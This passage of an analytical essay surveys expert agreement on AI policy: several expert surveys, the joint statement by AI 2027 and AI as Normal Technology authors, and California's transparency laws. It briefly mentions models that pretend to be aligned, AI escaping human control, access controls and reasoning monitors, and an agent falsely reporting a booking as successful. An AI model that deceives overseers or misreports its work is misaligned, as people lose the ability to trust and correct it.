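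Information security measures also had strong support. Of the 51 respondents, 88% agreed that companies' security should grow with the capabilities of their models until it matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies. Adequate protection against espionage had 97% support, and a system to track all copies of a powerful model's weights had 77%. On the two statements about computing power, 78% agreed that companies should register training runs above a certain size with a government body, and 80% agreed that they should increase the computing power used in their largest runs only gradually. The survey did not ask about export controls or other restrictions on chips.

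The measures differ more when only strong agreement is counted, with 86% for dangerous capability evaluations, 59% for intelligence-grade security and 37% for registering training runs. Schuett and colleagues suggest that respondents were unsure which government body should keep the register, which the survey deliberately left unspecified.

### Who answered, and what they agreed to

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the GovAI survey in 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both evaluators rated the paper highly. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in one evaluation. The evaluators' criticisms concern the choice of respondents, the choice of statements and how much abstract agreement can show.

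One evaluator asked whether the sample came disproportionately from people who already shared the priorities of AI safety, and the evidence suggests that it did. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies of the relevant kind, and none reported working in government. Muehlhauser, his colleague Holden Karnofsky and 11 employees of Google DeepMind were among the 33 respondents who let GovAI publish their names. Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun, the main proponents of the normal-technology view, are not on that list, although they could be among the 18 unnamed respondents. The answers also suggest a skewed sample, because an 84% majority for restricting the open release of powerful models would be surprising if many respondents favored open development.

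The other evaluator was concerned that some statements came from companies' existing practices, so employees were endorsing what their employers already did. Schuett and colleagues did draw partly on existing and planned practices, along with proposals from the literature and conversations with experts. Company employees also agreed more than academics on average, with means of 1.54 and 1.16 respectively on a scale from −2 to 2. But self-approval cannot explain all of the agreement, because most respondents also wanted an internal audit team, a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, none of which the companies appeared to have.

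Company employees were less enthusiastic about some practices that would constrain their employers. They averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before deployment, while academics averaged 1.5. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to detect any but large differences. If 80% of 13 academics support a practice, the usual margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

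The most serious criticism concerns the survey's wording. The Unjournal quotes an evaluator who thought the statements captured agreement in principle, without the trade-offs of real governance. Many use words that readers can interpret differently. Respondents were asked, for example, whether companies should take "adequate" measures against espionage, impose "appropriate" safety restrictions and pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Every statement also proposed doing something about safety, and none included a downside. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or less than half a minute per statement.

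Schuett and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that their list of experts was probably biased towards people they knew, and that abstract wording had probably raised the level of agreement. They defended the wording as "a feature, not a bug", because practices with broad support could become the starting point for detailed standards. This defence is reasonable for a survey meant to start that work, but much weaker for the claim that experts have settled what companies must do.

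The statements also did not specify when companies should act. As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, some respondents may have had the next year or two in mind and others the approach of artificial general intelligence. Two people could therefore both strongly agree that companies need intelligence-grade security, even if one expected the work to start immediately and the other in 2045. While the survey was open, GovAI held a workshop for the invited experts and asked what was holding up the creation of best practices. One obstacle they named was their different views on timelines. So even if people with different forecasts agree on a practice, those forecasts may lead them to disagree once they have to set a threshold or a date.

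The survey also leaves unclear who should decide. A person can believe that companies should commission audits and still oppose a law requiring them, so the results give little indication of how many respondents would support regulation.

### Whether the measures would work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on whether 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The respondents included specialists in those risks as well as in AI safety. About 41% worked in academia, 39% in non-profit organisations and 8% in industry.

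The strongest measure was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which between 70% and 91% thought effective, depending on the risk. Pre-deployment risk assessments received between 70% and 86%. Three measures can be compared roughly with GovAI's statements, although the wording differs:

| Measure | Companies should do it (2023) | Reduces weapons threats (2024) | Reduces disruption of critical sectors (2024) | Reduces harm to democracy (2024) | Reduces bias (2024) |
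|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 98% | 87% | 79% | 62% | 79% |
| Advanced information security | 88% | 66% | 63% | 49% | 36% |
| Registering large training runs | 78% | 46% | 42% | 32% | 34% |

The order is the same in every column, with audits first, security second and registration third. This shared order is better evidence than either survey alone, because the questions and most of the expertise were different. Registration ranked among the four weakest of the 27 measures for every risk. Security scored lower partly because between a fifth and a quarter of respondents did not know whether it would help.

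These figures are also fairly favourable to the measures, because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each one, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. Those assumptions remove most of the practical objections a sceptic might raise. However, loss of control over AI was not one of the four risks. Some people favour registering training runs so that governments know who is building the most powerful systems, and they may see more value in registration than the table shows.

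### Research worth paying for

Experts may agree that a measure is important even if more money would not quickly advance it. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers about 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated an area's importance by whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

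O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability. Six of the top ten involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Several kinds of security work scored high on importance but low on tractability. These included controlling access to models, managing the keys that protect weights, and confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data during processing. The researchers concluded that these problems probably need larger, multi-year programmes. Evaluations and security can therefore both have wide support while requiring very different amounts of resources.

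The ranking is based on very few answers. Only three people rated the top area, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and all gave it the maximum score of 5 for importance. Four people rated tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in each area and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew, so many respondents were judging the value of their own work. The survey also left out governance, so it did not measure support for any law or regulation.

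### National security professionals

The most recent survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), reports the views of 111 national security practitioners and experts, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, invited 350 people to take part through its professional networks and collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

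The respondents rated how well six kinds of measure would reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Testing and evaluation came first, with 74% giving it 4 or 5 out of 5, although the report's summary of the section gives 79%. International coordination came last. The published results include no question on controlling chips or securing model weights, but some respondents raised the theft of weights in written comments.

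Respondents agreed much less about the overall direction of policy. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. They also agreed more on the need for regulation than on its form. Among the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% wanted some regulatory standard for AI risks, but 36% preferred federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector, 31% sector rules alone, and 26% mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

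This survey also asked the same people for forecasts, which varied widely. The median chance they gave of AI operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Most respondents rated testing highly, but the totals cannot establish that forecasts do not matter. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 15% or less, and about a quarter did not rate testing highly. If these were the same people, views on testing would depend heavily on forecasts.

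Some 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. If roughly the same people answered this question and the one on forecasts, more than four-fifths of the quarter with the lowest forecasts must have agreed, even if every dissenter was in that quarter. This is the clearest example in any of the surveys of support that cannot depend much on a forecast, but the US government already accepts this restriction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cross-tabulated only each person's estimate of catastrophic risk with the highest risk that person thought society should accept. Of the 56 people who gave both figures, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

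### Whether experts have moved

The figures for testing and audits do not show that support is declining, although they were 98% in 2023, between 62% and 87% in 2024, and 74% in 2026. The surveys had different respondents and different questions: whether companies should do something, whether it would reduce a particular risk, and how effective it would be against catastrophe. One person could agree that companies should commission audits while doubting that audits would do much to protect democracy.

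The apparent rise in agreement between 2021 and 2023 has the same weakness. Muehlhauser was writing about which goals a funder should pursue, while GovAI asked which precautions companies should take, so his report of very little consensus and GovAI's 98% could both have been accurate at the same time. A person may think that every company should test its models and still be unsure whether a campaign for testing would do more good than harm, for example because it might make governments too confident in unreliable tests.

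There is a little evidence that individuals have moved toward specific policies. Muehlhauser, one of the veterans who lacked clear goals in 2021, later published a post called *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. It appeared a week before the GovAI survey opened, and he took part in that survey. But the closest later equivalent to his old question about faster or slower progress is the 2026 question about speed and safety, which divided the national security professionals almost evenly.

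The surveys are not fully independent either. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 studies. The Future of Life Institute employed three of the 2024 study's authors and funded the 2026 survey. It is an advocacy group behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. People who distrust these organisations may have been less likely to reply.

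The surveys indicate that since 2023, several groups of experts concerned with AI risk have favoured testing and outside scrutiny. Support for information security was somewhat weaker, and confidence in registering training runs was much weaker. The surveys do not show that these experts agreed less before 2023, or that people with other worldviews agree with them now.

### A survey that would test the claim

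A proper test would recruit similar numbers of people from each of the four worldviews and let holders of each view nominate some of the participants. Otherwise the overall result would mostly reflect who was invited. Suppose that 85% of people who fear a catastrophe support a rule, compared with 30% of those who do not. A sample with nine worried people for every sceptic would show about 80% support, while an evenly divided sample would show about 58%. With 100 people from each worldview, the margin of error for a group with 80% support would be about eight percentage points.

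A survey could ask each participant for their AI timelines and probability of catastrophe, then ask them to judge specific policies. To measure how much agreement depends on vague wording, the organisers could randomly show half the participants a general statement, such as that companies should commission outside audits. The other half would see a detailed rule, for instance that a company training a model above a stated size must pay for an audit, wait up to 60 days for the result and withhold the model if it fails. The survey would also need some proposals that cautious people tend to dislike, such as subsidies for open models, to detect participants who agree with everything.

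Participants should then answer the policy questions again under a different forecast, because two people can support the same rule today even though one of them would drop it if their forecast changed. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 would say whether the audit rule would still be worth its cost if they learned that transformative AI would not arrive before 2060, and someone with long timelines would answer as if it will arrive by 2030. The results should show support separately for each worldview and range of forecasts, and whether opponents think a measure is harmful or just too expensive.

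Measuring convergence would require surveying the same people more than once. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) did a version of this, a two-round policy Delphi, with European policymakers, researchers and non-governmental organisations. In a Delphi study, organisers question a panel repeatedly and usually show members a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This helps reveal where people disagree, but seeing the majority view can also push them towards it, so some participants should answer again without seeing the others' replies. Asking the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel the same policy questions over several rounds would show whether people's views on policy change when their timelines do.

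## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of points on which prominent holders of two opposed worldviews agreed. Three of its six authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, hold the superintelligence view, and two, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, hold the normal-technology view. The sixth, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, brought the others together and wrote the first draft.

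### How the essay came about

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) and *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) both appeared, and found a wide readership, in April 2025. *AI 2027* presents a scenario with two endings, one in which developers race ahead and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a forecast, not a recommendation. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median forecasts were later.

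The two groups argued before they collaborated. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to cautious institutions such as hospitals, where complex tools for predicting sepsis have had little success. Their critics replied that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users. They cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argued that this had happened mostly without hospitals deciding on it. AI companies face even fewer barriers to using their own newest models, so their research could speed up while the rest of the economy was still adapting.

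Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, thought the reply mostly didn't address their argument. Their critics saw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the central question. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI are in the outside world and that improving a system's design cannot remove them. They offered no point-by-point rebuttal and said moderated conversations had worked better.

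One such meeting led to the joint essay. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The aim was to find strongly held disagreements about the near term, but to their surprise they found none. Carlini then drafted a text from his conversations with the others, and they rewrote it several times until all of them accepted it.

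The workshop's failed search for disagreement is in some ways better evidence of agreement than the finished list of common ground, because anyone who sets out to write such a list will find something to put on it. But only three of the six took part in the workshop. The essay also covers just two of the four worldviews, and Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean, who helped write *AI 2027*, are not among its authors.

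### Five shared forecasts

The first five points are forecasts, and most of them depend on the term "strong AGI". The authors use it for AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Each side attached its own reading to the shared points:

| Shared forecast | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
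|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI | It may stop being normal somewhat before then | No reservation |
| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | It will probably arrive within the decade | Its arrival would mean their framework had failed |
| 3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | Some benchmarks are important evidence about automating AI research | Many jobs will remain that humans do better for at least 50 years |
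| 4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks | They agree, "though only barely" | It will not arrive any time soon |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | A far more important technology will very quickly follow | Barriers to adoption will set the pace |

The first two points reflect less agreement than they appear to. Both sides accept that the world will stop being normal if strong AGI arrives soon, and that it will stay roughly normal until strong AGI arrives. But they disagree about whether it will arrive soon.

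The two groups also picture the arrival of strong AGI somewhat differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is a property of a system together with its surroundings, so no company could produce it in a laboratory by training larger models. They think a system would have to learn from long use in the world, which would limit how fast it could develop. The AI Futures Project members also expect progress to be continuous, but they expect it to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

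The fourth point is the most specific. All six authors expected that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI systems unable to discover new science independently. None would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. An AI system might book a flight to London by mistake and then report success, whereas a travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but will not make that error.

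### Six points on policy

The remaining points concern policy. In the sixth, the authors note that nobody has solved alignment and recommend research on it, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and study its internal workings. They also say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep other safeguards in place.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard those safeguards as the main protection. They argue that a company can limit a system's access and check its work, much as a bank does with employees it cannot fully trust. The AI Futures Project members accept this for weaker systems but expect such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make solving alignment extremely important. Both sides therefore support a research budget but would divide it differently.

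The seventh point of agreement is that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. The AI Futures Project members added that it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once developers have rigorously shown that a system is aligned or under adequate control, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a job for people.

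The eighth and ninth points most resemble a legislative programme. Governments should require leading developers to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should evaluate models during training and at its end, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. Governments should also hire technical experts who can follow the industry and help test models, especially where national security is at stake.

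In the tenth point, the members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for its warnings, agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, since people benefit from the products, learn about their weaknesses and can use them to defend against attacks. The authors added that they were not recommending "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

The last point is that a secret intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capabilities hidden inside a company, would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to prevent an explosion, but they accepted the recommendation because secrecy would hinder oversight even without one. This is a notable concession, since they usually argue that risks come from deploying AI rather than developing it.

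The authors endorse independent evaluation but do not mention some of the most disputed subjects in AI policy: compute governance, export controls, the security of model weights and open release. These omissions don't prove disagreement, because the authors did not list the proposals they had considered and rejected. But judging by Narayanan and Kapoor's other writing, the authors probably left out export controls and open release because they disagree about them. The omission of weight security is harder to explain, since both sides worry about theft. Narayanan and Kapoor count stolen weights among the shocks that society should prepare for, and the AI Futures Project worries about Chinese companies stealing American models.

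### Why compromise fails for some policies

In the fourth part of their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already sorted policies by whether people with other worldviews could accept them. Their overall strategy is to build resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They took the idea from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compared it with risk analysis, precaution and liability. Risk analysis and precaution require governments to identify dangers before a technology is in use, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is too difficult with AI. Resilience involves preparing to limit damage that nobody can predict in detail.

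They divided resilience policies into four groups:

| Policies | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting democratic foundations, such as a free press and fair labour markets | Help | Help |
| Building capacity through research on risks, transparency rules and expertise in government | Help | Help |
| Early warning systems, stronger defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Help | Help |
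| Open model releases, more competition and several competing regulators | Help | May make AI harder to control |

Most of the joint essay's recommendations on transparency, government expertise and defence were already in the second and third groups. Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped that people with other worldviews would accept these policies, and seven months later three prominent opponents did. This is evidence of agreement on action, but weaker evidence of action convergence, because at least one side had not changed its position.

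Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromising between the two worldviews, as policymakers usually do when two sides disagree, is "unlikely to work" for AI. Transparency needs no such compromise because it reduces risk under both worldviews, although governments still have to balance the interests of companies and outsiders. For nonproliferation and open release, they think no compromise can satisfy both sides. Defending against a superintelligence means concentrating control over AI in a few hands, whereas defending against people who use AI to attack others or entrench their own power means spreading control widely.

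Suppose a government licenses thirty companies to train powerful models, as a compromise between licensing three and setting no limit. People who hold the superintelligence view would still worry that any one of the thirty could lose control of its system, and people who hold the normal-technology view would still object to a protected market that keeps out independent researchers and small competitors. The scheme could have the drawbacks of both approaches without the main benefit of either.

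The argument is weaker for policies that can vary in timing as well as strength. A company could wait three months before publishing a model's weights while software makers fixed the flaws the model had found. The delay would burden open developers much less than a ban, and it could reduce the damage under either view. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to go ahead with open release but stay ready to change course is also a kind of compromise over time, though it cannot undo releases already made.

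Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that nonproliferation can be enforced. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and falling costs bring training within reach of more organisations. Governments would therefore need ever harsher measures to maintain the same restriction, while criminals would ignore licensing rules. They would rather stop attacks closer to the target. A request for a persuasive email can look the same from a marketer as from a fraudster, but a mail filter can check incoming messages for signs of fraud, whatever tool wrote them.

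Narayanan and Kapoor think some safety measures might make AI more dangerous. For example, a developer could give a chatbot access to a user's search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. The chatbot would then hold more private data and make more decisions by itself. They fear that many such choices would create the powerful, autonomous systems that advocates of nonproliferation want to prevent. This is a good reason not to let models police their users, but some forms of nonproliferation, such as limiting the number of companies that train large models, need not give any model more authority.

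The strongest objection to relying on resilience comes from the superintelligence view. Mail filters and patched software work against human criminals using AI, and perhaps against AI systems of roughly human ability. But if a system could plan far better than the people defending against it, preparing to recover might not be enough, and no one could recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such systems are not foreseeable, so here the policy dispute does depend on a forecast.

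Despite this, they care more about common ground in policy than about agreement in beliefs. They think that anyone who mixes the two worldviews risks contradiction, and they doubt that evidence will end the dispute. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add the practical reason that even the easy policies both sides accept will be hard to put into effect. If governments can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want. The reasoning resembles Sunstein's. But he was writing about judges who had to reach a decision, and legislators can fail to pass anything.

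### Robust policies or shared forecasts

The agreement on policy has two possible explanations. The measures may be robust, so that each side would support them even if the other side's forecasts turned out to be right. Or the two sides may have wanted the same things in 2025 because they had similar expectations for the next few years. The Asterisk essay favors the first explanation and describes many of the actions as sensible in any possible future. But it opens with shared forecasts, which the two sides held in common partly because of when the essay was written.

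Between April and November 2025, the AI Futures Project members lengthened their timelines for strong AGI. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. With a median of 2028, Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed in April that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

The shared forecast did not last. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines and gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

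The prediction that AI would not independently discover new science before 2029 has also held up poorly. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. Further proofs followed, some from Google. Because a mathematician took part, the Riemann proof does not strictly refute a forecast about independent discovery, but it is a major discovery made more than two years before the forecast's date.

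Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) interpret this progress differently. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they write that AI has advanced quickly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that the gap between those tasks and open-ended work is growing. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. The new mathematics is consistent with their account, because a proof that software can check is about as easy to verify as any result in science. Their account would be harder to reconcile with an AI system that reliably chose worthwhile research questions and answered them by experiment.

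Narayanan and Kapoor now pay more attention to recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. By November, measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement was the first item on the research agenda of STABL, the organisation he and Kapoor founded with Rishi Bommasani. They have not adopted the forecast in *AI 2027*, but they are now investigating the question their critics called central.

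The year after the joint essay therefore provides a rough test of whether the agreement rested only on shared expectations about the next few years. If it did, it should have broken down when the AI Futures Project members came to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027. If the measures were robust, support for them should have continued.

### What each side proposed in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan set out their position in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their account of AI's slow economic effects but thought AI's risks might justify extraordinary regulation, such as stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan define an extraordinary intervention by three features: it restricts activity because of expected harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it burdens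 people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government, for example through emergency powers. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

Their main historical comparison is with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of these weapons has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open weights and even paid online access, and then do the same for the next powerful technology. They ask people who favour such controls to specify where the restrictions would stop.

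Governments have overreached in this way before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

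Their best argument for resilience also comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human can match. Defenders used them too, with deeper access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet had a painful period when teenagers brought down major websites. To avoid repeating it, they want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to find their own weaknesses, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

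They don't reject every restriction. They consider voluntary testing before release relatively mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They see chip export controls as modest but not very effective at keeping dangerous abilities scarce. If restrictions can provide only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to use those months to strengthen defences.

The AI Futures Project went much further. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways for the US government to slow its own companies, starting with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. On 1 December, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown like the one in the group's *AI 2040* scenario.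 Lifland also wants governments to be able to block a model's training as well as its release.

A pause is clearly extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's first test, because it would restrict companies before the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The second test fits less well, because Kapoor and Narayanan were writing mainly about misuse, where a criminal does the harm and the developer only supplied a tool. Lifland fears that a developer will lose control of its own system, which would make the developer directly responsible. Whether a pause meets the third test depends on how the government imposes it, since an emergency order would bypass the normal process but an act of Congress would not. Kapoor and Narayanan's case against a legislated pause must therefore rest mostly on their doubts about the danger and about whether a pause would work.

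The points they had agreed on in 2025 nevertheless reappear in both programmes:

| Agreed in 2025 | AI Futures Project in 2026 | Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research backed by other defences | Build no existentially dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to make it safe | Treat alignment as one defence among many and make resilience central |
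| Transparency and outside audits | Mandatory testing, with independent evaluators inside companies | Transparency, audits and legal protection for outside researchers |
| Expertise in government | Measure capabilities and adjust limits on companies accordingly | Run early warning systems and help defenders prepare |
| Wider use of AI | Keep existing models available during a pause, but allow governments to block dangerous releases | Help institutions adapt so that people benefit |
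| Watching for a secret intelligence explosion | Slow or stop the research that could cause one | Measure progress towards recursive self-improvement |

Support for transparency, outside audits and government expertise has held up best. Lifland still supports these measures with far shorter timelines than he had in 2025, and Kapoor and Narayanan still support them while rejecting his forecast. This is reasonable evidence that the measures are robust across the two worldviews. The evidence is limited because Kapoor and Narayanan have not come to expect superintelligence soon, and nobody knows what they would support if they did. All three also have some reason to stand by a list they publicly signed.

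The agreement on the spread of AI partly survived. One option from Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to run models for outside users, leaving less for building stronger ones. Customers could keep using today's AI, which is compatible with what both sides said in 2025. But Lifland also supports blocking releases, so he no longer treats wider use as a safe default for each new model. Neither programme would relax the rule against giving AI control of critical systems, so that agreement survived too.

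The two sides still disagree about how to act on the same information. Suppose an auditor reports that a company's unreleased model can do most of the work of AI research. Under Lifland's proposals, the government could order the company to stop training the model's successor. Kapoor and Narayanan would want the finding published so that others could examine it and prepare, but they see government approval of each new model as a step towards permanent control over what people may build and publish.

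Better measurement could narrow that dispute, and the six authors wrote in 2025 that they were working together on indicators of which future was approaching. Narayanan and Kapoor have since launched CRUX, which gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks. Its first paper lists seventeen authors, none from *AI 2027*, according to *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026), published by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. The joint work on indicators may be continuing elsewhere, but the two sides did not design CRUX together, so the AI Futures Project has not committed in advance to changing its forecasts if the results contradict them.

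## Transparency rules for AI developers

In October 2024, a year before the Asterisk essay, Daniel Kokotajlo found common ground with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and one of the best-known critics of early AI regulation. They proposed that AI companies tell the public more about what they are building. Three states have since passed transparency laws, so we can see what legislators, lobbyists and officials did with the idea.

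The two had just been on opposite sides of a fight over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Kokotajlo supported the bill, Ball opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September. About two weeks later, they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME. They proposed that:

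1. A company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it achieved this, and a government institute could publish the news without naming the company.
2. It should publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did.
3. It should publish safety cases, which explain why a model will pursue its intended goals or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the documents.
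4. The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks. Both men thought the final text of SB 1047 came close to the ideal on this point.

They explained their reasons in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Both feared that a small group would control very powerful AI in secret. Kokotajlo imagined people everywhere relying on AI systems whose real instructions only a few company insiders knew. Publishing a model's principles addresses that danger. His case for publishing safety arguments came from his time at OpenAI, where researchers had argued in the cafeteria about whether training might produce a model that only pretends to be aligned. He wanted academics and the public to join that conversation.

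Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about what transparency should lead to. Ball thought companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years, because nobody could write good rules for such an uncertain period. He expected better information to improve everyone's incentives, and whistleblowers to keep companies honest without government audits. Kokotajlo wanted to move decisions from companies to government, and saw transparency as preparation for "more competent weighty regulations" later.

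Their forecasts differed more about danger than about timing. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, but thought a model was unlikely to turn against humanity. The joint proposal is therefore stronger evidence that people can agree on transparency rules when they disagree about risk than when they have very different timelines.

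### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group on AI policy. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), recommended "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. In July 2025 state senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the report's advice, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September. According to the United States Studies Centre, Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law.

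Accounts by the law firm ZwillGen and the Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, show how much he gave up:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing $100 million or more | Main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Safety procedures before training begins | A published safety framework and reports on models |
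| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut a model down fully | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for those reporting violations or extreme risks | Protection for a narrower group of employees |
| Penalties | A percentage of the cost of computing power | At most $1 million for a first violation |

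Both bills also used the amount of computing power in training to identify the models they covered.

Newsom was the most important former opponent to accept the second bill. OpenAI and Meta gave it what the United States Studies Centre calls soft support, while industry lobby groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) before Wiener added the transparency duties, so the vote is little evidence of support for transparency.

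Ball also supported SB 53. He told 80,000 Hours that SB 1047's liability provisions had seemed premature and that he had been less confident than its supporters about the exact nature of the catastrophic risks. Conversations with those supporters helped change his mind, as did the September 2024 release of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The model convinced him that superhuman coding and mathematics were near. His support for SB 53 was therefore partly a case of belief convergence, because both the bill and his forecast had changed.

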